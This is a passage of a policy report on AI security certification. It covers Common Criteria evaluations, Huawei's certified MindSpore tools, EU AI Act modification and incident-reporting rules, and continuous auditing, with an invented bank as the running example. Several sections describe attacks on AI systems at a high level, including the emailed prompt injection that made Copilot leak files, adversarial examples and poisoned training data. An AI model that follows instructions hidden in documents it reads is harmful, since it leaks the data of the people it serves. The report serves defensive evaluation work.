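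ISO27001security criticises the standard for largely disregarding accidents and insiders. The standard's title included "threats and failures" when Bezombes and colleagues recorded it in 2023, but the published title has "threats and compromises" instead. The standard would therefore also be a poor fit for cases where an AI assistant exceeds its authority without an attacker.

### Six ordinary controls applied to AI

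Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) agree with Bezombes and colleagues that AI is essentially software. *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, their guide from the research centre CSET, advises organisations to use existing security processes wherever possible and to modify them where AI differs. The next table applies this approach to six common controls.

| Control | In ordinary software | In an AI system | Fit |
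|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Lists servers, programs and data | The same list, with training data, weights, hidden instructions and document stores added | Carries over |
| Input checking | Rejects anything in the wrong format | Works for a loan form, but cannot reliably recognise a malicious instruction in a payslip | Carries over for fixed fields; no equivalent for free text |
| Component list | Names each library and its version, so that staff can look up known flaws | Must also name the base model, its adapters and the datasets | Needs extension |
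| Code signing | Shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since | Works the same way for weights and datasets | Carries over |
| Penetration testing | One successful attack reveals a flaw, which the developer fixes | Testers need many attempts, and must report the success rate and the attacker's resources | Needs extension |
| Patching | Replaces faulty code | Works for libraries; retraining only changes how often an attack on the model succeeds | Carries over for code; no equivalent for learned weaknesses |

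The software security controls that carry over to AI establish what a file is and where it came from. A signature works the same way on model weights as on a program because both are files, but neither a signature nor a hash can reveal a backdoor in the weights.

Component lists are less useful for AI models than for ordinary software. Public databases record which versions of a software library have which flaws, so a developer's list of libraries can be checked against them. Patel notes that this search goes by name, so it misses any library the developer has not disclosed. Even when a model's list is complete, public databases contain little about weaknesses in weights. Like records of training data, the list is mostly useful after an incident, when the bank could quickly check whether its language model was trained on a poisoned dataset.

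In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards seemed to lack ways to trace the origin of data and AI components, as well as measures such as robustness metrics. SP 800-218A has since partly addressed tracing, but the lack of measures is much harder to fix.

A fix is easier to confirm in ordinary software than in an AI model. If a bank finds a flaw in the library that reads PDF files, it can install the corrected version, repeat the attack once and be fairly sure that the flaw is gone. If a broker has been getting bad loans approved by changing job titles on loan applications, the bank can retrain the model on those applications with the right answers. The same applications will then probably fail, but the broker can try different job titles, and the retrained model may have new weak spots elsewhere.

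The national AI requirements mostly keep existing software security controls and add to them, as NIST's control overlays do. Even the limit on an AI system's permissions in ETSI EN 304 223 is an old rule about users' access rights applied to a model. The draft European standard prEN 18282 is an exception, because it leaves conventional security to other standards.

### A Common Criteria evaluation of the scoring model

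Suppose the bank wants a Common Criteria certificate for its scoring model and hires an accredited laboratory. The bank first defines what will be evaluated. It includes the scoring program, the current weights file, the log and the interface that receives applications. It excludes the assistant and the directory its staff use to log in.

The directory is tempting to leave out because the security target can assume that it works, and the laboratory will then not test it. Patel accepts that each such assumption may be reasonable but warns that enough of them leave an evaluation with little substance.

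Access control is easy to specify. The bank defines four roles (loan officer, administrator, auditor and the retraining program) and five actions, such as scoring an application or replacing the weights. That gives 20 combinations, and the security target states which are allowed. An evaluator can try all 20 in a day, and the product fails if a forbidden one succeeds, such as a loan officer replacing the weights.

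An evaluator can count a refused request only if the system refused it for the right reason, because an offline server also refuses every request. Patel therefore recommends that products record why they reject a request.

Next, the bank wants to require that the model "resists manipulated inputs". The evaluator asks which inputs count as manipulated. If an applicant's job title changes from sales assistant to sales manager, the applicant may have lied or been promoted, and the model receives the same words in both cases. So the requirement cannot be stated in terms of the input alone.

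A longer repayment period lowers the monthly payment, so some applicants who were rejected can afford the loan over a longer period. A rule that changing the period must never turn a rejection into an approval would therefore be wrong for them. A complete specification would have to give the correct answer for every possible application, and a bank that had one wouldn't need a model.

Testing every case is also impossible. If an application lists 24 facts, each with only ten possible values, there are 10²⁴ different applications. At a million tests a second, the evaluator would need about 32 billion years.

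Common Criteria evaluations usually check a product against a list of what it must do, one item at a time. For example, a firewall's security target can list the encryption methods the firewall supports, and an evaluator can test each one. Patel finds that this approach does not work for machine learning, because a model's behaviour is a learned function rather than a list. He considers it an open question what a security requirement for a classifier should specify.

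The laboratory also carries out a vulnerability analysis. In evaluations against protection profiles, evaluators search public sources for known flaws and then test the product against an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The search would find known flaws in the scoring program's libraries but nothing about the scoring model, because the bank trained it and nobody else has seen it.

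Assuming a modest attacker is less of a problem here, because a dishonest broker needs no special equipment. But if the evaluator gets one bad application approved, there is no faulty line of code to report. Without an agreed limit on the number of errors, the evaluator has no grounds for failing the product.

The last problem is how long evaluation takes. Patel reports that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The bank retrains its model every year, so if the evaluation took nine months, the certificate would be up to date for only three months.

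The bank could still get a certificate by making a narrower claim. Its security target might reuse the test from its self-assessment under the EU AI Act, with the same 2% limit and ten misleading variants of each rejected application. A laboratory can check that claim, but it would not cover a broker who tries more than ten variants.

### Huawei's certified framework

The Chinese company Huawei has used the Common Criteria in a similar way. Its MindSpore is a set of open-source tools for building and running AI models. One component creates adversarial examples and retrains image classifiers to resist them. The Common Criteria have no requirements for this but allow developers to define new ones, so Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) adds a class of requirements called "Artificial Intelligence".

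The new requirements are templates with blanks for the attack or defence, the type of model, what the attacker knows, and the accuracy the model must keep. Huawei filled them in with named attacks from research papers and standard image datasets.

In one test, a classifier sorts small photographs into ten groups with 94.9% accuracy. An attacker who knows the model's parameters may then change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. These changes reduce accuracy to zero. After retraining with MindSpore's defence, the model classifies 43.6% of the altered photographs correctly, above the pass mark of 34.8%.

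This pass mark is exactly 80% of the result that Huawei had measured, and the other defence tests that use such a mark set it the same way. Passing therefore shows that the product still works about as well as it did in Huawei's own tests. The mark isn't based on how much resistance a user needs, and a model that misclassified 65% of the altered photographs would still have passed.

The defence also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.9% to 83.5%. A bank that accepted a similar drop in accuracy would make many more wrong decisions about honest applicants in order to stop a few dishonest ones.

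The Dutch scheme certified MindSpore 1.9 at EAL4, with an added requirement on handling reported flaws. Brown (2024), in *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9*, reports that the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests and spent six weeks on penetration testing, mainly attacking protected models with adversarial examples made by other tools. They found no exploitable vulnerabilities. An earlier version received an EAL2 certificate in 2022.

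The scope of the evaluation is very narrow. Huawei names evasion of image classifiers as the only threat, and assumes that the training data is trustworthy and that nobody can break into the computers. The evaluation therefore does not cover data poisoning or theft. It also excludes the models that customers build and the running of those models, so the certificate would not cover the bank's scoring model even if the bank had built it with MindSpore.

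The experiment was still useful because it showed that a laboratory can evaluate a claim about adversarial examples if the claim names the attack, the data, the attacker's knowledge and the limit. It also showed that the label could mislead buyers, who might expect an AI product marked "EAL4" to have models that are hard to fool. The level describes how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product, which in this case included a model that fails on more than half of the altered images.

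Assessors have also tried broader schemes. Huawei's cloud service for reading text in images was assessed against AIC4, the German criteria for AI cloud services. According to MindSpore, tests showed that the model that finds blocks of text was only 66% accurate under attack. The developers then added defences, so the assessment seems to have improved the product. In Germany, researchers at Fraunhofer wrote a catalogue for assessing AI applications. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) applies it to a real one. Such catalogues also cover fairness, transparency and data protection, so a good overall result may be weak evidence that a system resists attacks.

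### New methods for evaluating AI

International standards bodies are now trying to fill the gap. New editions of most parts of the Common Criteria came out in May 2026, according to iTeh's *May 2026* (2026), but the main AI project, ISO/IEC 26160, had begun only three months earlier. It is meant to explain how evaluators should apply the existing rules to AI functions. ISO says it will also consider a class of security requirements for AI, similar to the one Huawei wrote for itself.

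A second project, ISO/IEC 25959, concerns the attacker. Common Criteria evaluators already rate an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it takes. An attack that takes a broker two afternoons and an ordinary loan form would get a very low rating, while one that requires stealing the model's weights first would get a higher rating. A product can claim to resist attackers up to a certain rating.

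This could solve part of the problem that Kurakin and colleagues exposed, because test results would come with a standard description of the attacker. But the ratings may not stay valid for long. An attack that took an expert a month in 2025 might take a group of AI agents an afternoon, and its rating would then have to fall.

The original plan, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, was a table of ratings for image recognition, in uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars. By autumn 2026 the work had grown to include language models and agents. The editors were still developing attack scenarios and might need further projects to test their ratings on a model product, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the summary of a talk at the yearly Common Criteria conference.

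Since 2025, France's cybersecurity agency has worked with French laboratories on general methods for evaluating products that contain AI models. The methods are based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the methods as independent of any particular use or evaluation level, and the agency now wants international approval for them.

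Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs doubts that evaluators need to attack the model itself. In *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), he and his colleagues propose ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, aimed at the AI-specific assets listed in prEN 18282.

For the bank, testers would try to get at the old loan files, the weights and the hidden instructions. This is practical, and laboratories could start soon because they already have the skills. The method would work against an intruder who wants to swap the scoring model's file, but it seems much weaker against the fraud ring and the broker, who never touch a protected asset and submit applications like everyone else. A certificate based on this method should state clearly that ordinary testing doesn't cover resistance to those two.

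None of this work is close to producing certificates for models. In March 2026 the Common Criteria users' forum still listed AI among "emerging areas" for a possible new technical community, the type of group that writes shared protection profiles (CCUF (2026)). Such groups reported on network devices, databases, printers, biometrics and disk encryption at that autumn's conference, but the agenda lists no report from an AI group (ICCC (2026)).

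### Does AI need standards of its own?

Recent incidents give some support to the view that existing standards are enough. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, containing users' chats and secret keys, was open to anyone on the internet. That summer two researchers logged in to the system behind McDonald's recruitment chatbot with the password "123456" and could have read the records of millions of job applicants. In August attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy customer data from hundreds of companies.

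All three systems used AI, but none of these failures involved the model's learned behaviour. An access review under ISO/IEC 27001 should have caught the first two, and tighter control of login tokens would have limited the third. In February 2026 Wiz reported a similar failure at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which had left its database open and exposed its users' login tokens. A company that spent its security budget on adversarial examples while leaving such flaws unfixed would have its priorities wrong.

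There is also already a lot of AI guidance. In an earlier study, CSET's researchers collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents and reduced them to 258. Crichton and colleagues list the amount of overlapping guidance among the obstacles to using AI securely. A small company might benefit more from one standard it already knows than from several new ones.

Some attacks have no counterpart in the older software security standards. In June 2025 the company Aim Security showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's files without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no victims. The attack would have worked even if an auditor had found every password strong and every library up to date.

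Incident counts probably also understate attacks on models. An open database is easy to recognise, but if a broker manipulates a bank's scoring model, the bank sees only another unpaid loan among thousands. A stranger who uses the scores to identify the bank's past borrowers leaves behind only a few ordinary queries. So the incidents show that conventional flaws are common, but they are weak evidence that attacks on models are rare.

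Standards based only on past incidents would also always be somewhat behind, since companies keep giving assistants more access to other systems.

Speed is an argument for separate AI standards, but not a very strong one, because ISO/IEC 27090 itself took four years. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* notes that the project started in the year ChatGPT appeared. A short AI supplement would be faster to revise than the whole Common Criteria, but only if its publisher does not use the same slow procedure.

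Adding a small number of AI requirements to the existing standards is better than creating a completely separate AI certificate, which a company could hold while leaving its database open. HITRUST already avoids this problem by attaching its AI requirements to an ordinary security assessment. The added requirements should cover what the older standards cannot: tracing training data, limiting what a model may do with other systems, and testing its behaviour against a described attacker.

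The invented bank should therefore extend the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to the team that trains the scoring model. This extension is mostly routine work. The bank should also have someone attack the model and the assistant and describe exactly how they did it. A Common Criteria certificate would be a poor use of its money until someone works out what a certificate for a model should guarantee.

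## Keeping an approval valid as models, attacks and flaws change

A certificate or test report describes an AI system as it was on the day of the examination. For the invented bank, any of these events could make the description out of date:

- The bank retrains its scoring model on another year of loans.
- Staff rewrite the assistant's instructions or connect it to a new tool.
- A supplier replaces the language model that the assistant runs on.
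- Somebody publishes a better attack.

The ETSI standard EN 304 223 recommends new tests after a major update, and American authorisation relies on continuous monitoring. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a change is a "substantial modification".

### Substantial modification

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change counts as a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again but need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. An outside company that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

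If the bank had assessed its assistant as a tool that only writes summaries, letting it send email would probably count, because a hidden instruction could then make it leak customer records. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI supervisor, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

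Whether the approval stays valid after yearly retraining depends on what the bank documented beforehand. Suppose its documentation states that it will retrain every January on the previous year's loans and release the new model only if a broker can turn at most 2% of rejections into approvals. The bank could release a retrained model that scores 1.4% under this plan, but one that scores 2.6% would need at least a new assessment first.

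This gives providers a reason to plan carefully, but also to keep their plans vague. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. Because the bank assesses itself, it also decides whether it foresaw a change, and nobody outside the bank checks that decision at the time. The Act does require providers to have written procedures for managing modifications as part of their quality management. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the standard on quality management came out in October 2026, the first of the Act's planned standards to appear.

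Small changes can also add up. If a broker can manipulate 0.8% of rejected applications and each of ten updates adds 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks important, but the broker can manipulate 2.8% by the end. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. He otherwise recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule, which would benefit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, companies that supported or contributed to the series his paper belongs to. The periodic check seems worthwhile, since the bank already has the test and only needs to compare each result with the original result instead of last year's.

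The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar definition, and the draft guidance on it offers a better test for security. According to Schnurr, the test is whether an update opens up new ways of attacking the product or changes how likely or harmful a known risk is. The final version of the guidance, with 67 practical examples, came out in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The AI Office was still working on its guidelines for the AI Act in June.

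### When a supplier changes the model

The bank runs a downloaded copy of its language model, so the weights change only when someone with access to its servers changes them. If it rented the model over the internet instead, the supplier could replace it overnight, and the bank's first sign of the change might be a different style of summary.

Whether such a replacement is a substantial modification again depends on whether the initial assessment allowed for it. Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely does not specify how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about changes. The bank could therefore unknowingly be running a loan system that nobody has assessed, and it would still be responsible for that system.

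The written agreement that the Act requires between a provider and its suppliers could require 60 days' notice of a model change and keep the old version available until the bank has repeated its tests. A small bank may not be able to get such terms from a large supplier, but it can still send the model the same 50 documents every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Different answers would suggest a new model, though the model's resistance to attack could change without affecting the answers.

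A change to one system can also make another work worse. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. If an update makes the first system more accurate, the alarms may still get worse because their settings were based on the old estimates. At the bank, a new language model might report income before tax where the old one reported it after tax. The unchanged scoring model would then approve too many loans.

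### A new attack on an unchanged system

A newly published attack is not a modification, because the system itself has not changed. The bank's declaration of conformity therefore stays in place even if the attack works almost every time, and no rule sets a date for the next test. However, Article 15 requires appropriate security throughout the system's life, and the bank, as the provider, must monitor the system in use. A bank that knew of the attack and did nothing would therefore probably break the law.

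Certificates from notified bodies expire after at most four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products, while self-assessments have no expiry date. Even four years is far too long to rely on evidence about prompt injection, because automated attackers became much stronger during 2026 alone. A duty to repeat the attack tests every year with current methods, even if the system hasn't changed, would close most of this gap.

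### How continuous auditing works

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, replaces occasional audits with automatic checks that run throughout a system's life. It is voluntary, and the AI Act does not prescribe this method. The provider translates each requirement into something a program can measure. One of ETSI's two examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support requests:

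1. Source. Data protection law and Article 15 of the AI Act apply.
2. Quality dimensions. The relevant ones are privacy and accountability.
3. Risk. The assistant could put names or phone numbers into its summaries or logs.
4. Requirement. Answers and logs contain no readable personal data.
5. Metric. A scanner may find personal data in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries.
6. Measurement. The scanner runs every week and whenever the company deploys a new version.

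In the example, the scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of cases, so the system passes. The requirement weakens from "no personal data" in step 4 to "at most 0.5%" in step 5. ETSI's reason, that scanners raise false alarms, is fair. But with 10,000 outputs a month, the limit would also allow 50 real leaks, plus any the scanner missed.

Checks can use logs, model weights, data samples, test results and configuration files. They run each time the provider deploys a new model, and otherwise as often as the provider has specified for each requirement. An unusual event, such as a security anomaly, can also trigger checks.

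The other example monitors "data drift", which means that the data a system now receives no longer resembles its training data. The measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*)

*eᵢ* is the share of group *i* in the training data and *aᵢ* is its share now. Suppose 50% of the bank's past applicants had low incomes, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The low-income group adds −0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.10, to the index, the high-income group adds 0.2 × ln(2), or 0.14, and the medium-income group adds nothing. The index is 0.24, above the limit of 0.20 in ETSI's example.

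In ETSI's example, a fictional company measures 0.27 and fails the check. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data. In general, after a failed check, the provider or assessor must revoke or adjust the system's conformity status, and the next round of checks shows whether the repair worked. The specification does not require anyone to switch the system off in the meantime.

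A drift alarm would miss the fraud ring that repays small loans through one phone shop. If the ring raised that shop's share of the bank's loans from 1% to 2.5%, the index for that shop against all others would be only about 0.014. Both of ETSI's examples concern accidents. A measure that detects accidents well can detect almost nothing when an attacker keeps the numbers normal.

### What automation leaves to people

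People still have to choose the requirements, justify the limits and review the reports. They also decide which risks to accept, and under the specification the assessment no longer covers an accepted risk. If the bank decided that the fraud ring was too unlikely to matter, no check would test for it.

Automatic checks also repeat tests that somebody wrote. The bank could run an attacking program against its assistant every week, with a fixed number of attempts, and track the program's success rate. That would be much better than replaying old attacks, but someone would have to keep replacing that program with a stronger one.

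The method works with self-assessment, outside assessment or certification. For certification, ETSI describes a "living certificate", where the certification body's computers continuously read the evidence and can renew or revoke the certificate. A provider's checks can also use the results that a supplier publishes about its own component, which could help when models are replaced without notice. Both ideas depend on honest data from the company under assessment, which also leads the choice of metrics, as in an ordinary self-assessment.

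There is little evidence so far of how well this works in practice. The companies in the two examples are invented, and ETSI (2026) named no users when it announced the specification in January.

### Recording a flaw that appears only sometimes

Security specialists give each publicly known software flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone knows which flaw a warning or update refers to. They use CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) to rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

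Both already cover some AI products. CVE-2025-32711 is a flaw that let attackers extract files through Microsoft's Copilot assistant by sending an email, and Microsoft rated it 9.3. A weakness that a model learned in training has also received a number, CVE-2019-20634. Attackers could collect the scores that Proofpoint's email filter added to messages, train a copy of the filter's model, and use the copy to write malicious emails that scored well.

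Deciding what counts as one flaw is harder. An attacker can word a hidden instruction in endless ways, so giving each wording its own number would be useless. A single number for prompt injection in general would stay open forever, and the bank would learn nothing from it about its own assistant. The most useful entry describes a product and what an attacker can make it do, for example "version 3 sends email on instructions found in uploaded documents". The maker can then fix that problem by changing the software around the model.

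Severity scores fit less well, because CVSS version 3.1 rates an attack's complexity only as "low" or "high". An attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user, and that exposes confidential data without altering anything, scores 7.5 if its complexity is low and 5.9 if it is high. Suppose a hidden instruction works half the time, and retraining cuts this to once in 200 attempts. The success rate has fallen a hundredfold, but the score might stay at 7.5 or fall to 5.9, depending on who does the scoring. An attacker who tries the instruction in 1,000 payslips still has a 99% chance of at least one success.

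Some ordinary software flaws can also be exploited only occasionally, such as those that depend on two events happening in a particular order. A programmer can usually remove such a flaw completely, but for a learned weakness, the best available fix may only lower the attack's success rate. A record of a learned weakness should therefore state the success rate, the number of attempts, who attacked, and what the system was allowed to do at the time.

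If no patch exists, the bank can remove the assistant's access to email, have staff approve each message, or stop using the assistant for documents from strangers. The record should then describe the flaw as contained rather than fixed, because the model will still follow the instruction if somebody later restores that access.

Publishing flaws is also more difficult. Researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to release an update before they publish a flaw. Waiting protects nobody if the update never comes, but publishing the exact text of a successful injection lets attackers use it at once, because it often works again. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the attack can do and which permissions it needs, and give the exact text only to the maker and testers.

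### Who must report, and how soon

The EU, California and New York require companies to report some incidents to the authorities, but the events that trigger a report differ widely.

| Law and who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does a security attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026: makers of products with digital elements | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning in 24 hours and details in 72; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available, or for an incident a month after the details | The national incident response team and ENISA, through one platform | Yes, attacks are the main subject |
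| Article 73 of the EU AI Act: providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where it happened | Only if it leads to one of the listed harms |
| California's SB 53: developers of the most capable models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases a suitable authority, such as the police | Theft of or tampering with weights counts if it causes death or injury |
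| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027: large developers of such models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious, whatever its cause, if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents. An attack could cause any of these.

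Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also requires the provider to investigate an incident, and forbids it from altering the system in a way that could hide the causes before it has informed the authorities. A bank under attack would want to change the assistant's permissions within minutes. It can do so and still comply by saving a complete copy of the system and sending a short first report, since the article allows an incomplete report with the rest to follow.

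Suppose a hidden instruction makes the bank's assistant email one customer's records to a fraudster:

- The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply if the bank built the assistant for itself. If it had bought the assistant, the vendor would probably have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack. It is less clear whether the vendor must report again each time somebody finds a new wording.
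- Article 73 might apply, because the leak may breach data protection duties. But the rules that make credit scoring high-risk start only in December 2027, and the assistant would have to be part of that system.
- The two American laws don't apply, because the bank doesn't develop leading models.
- The EU's general data protection law normally gives the bank 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the incident is major, the bank must also tell its financial supervisor, usually within a day, under DORA, the EU's law on computer security in finance.

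The bank's duties with the shortest deadlines thus come from laws that are not about AI. Article 73 requires a provider that already has equivalent duties, as banks probably do under DORA, to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The EU and the American states differ more on theft of a leading model's weights. In California, SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only if somebody is killed or injured. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as the law firm act legal quotes it in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice for these models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. California would do better to require developers to report the theft itself, because a warning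 after somebody is killed or injured would be late.

None of the four laws in the table would normally require a report about the broker who gets bad loans approved. The bank loses money, but no customer's rights are infringed, and the loss is probably too small to count as serious harm to property. Other banks with similar models would therefore not hear of the method, and the authorities would not learn how often self-assessed models fail under attack. Financial supervisors could collect such cases without naming the banks, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.
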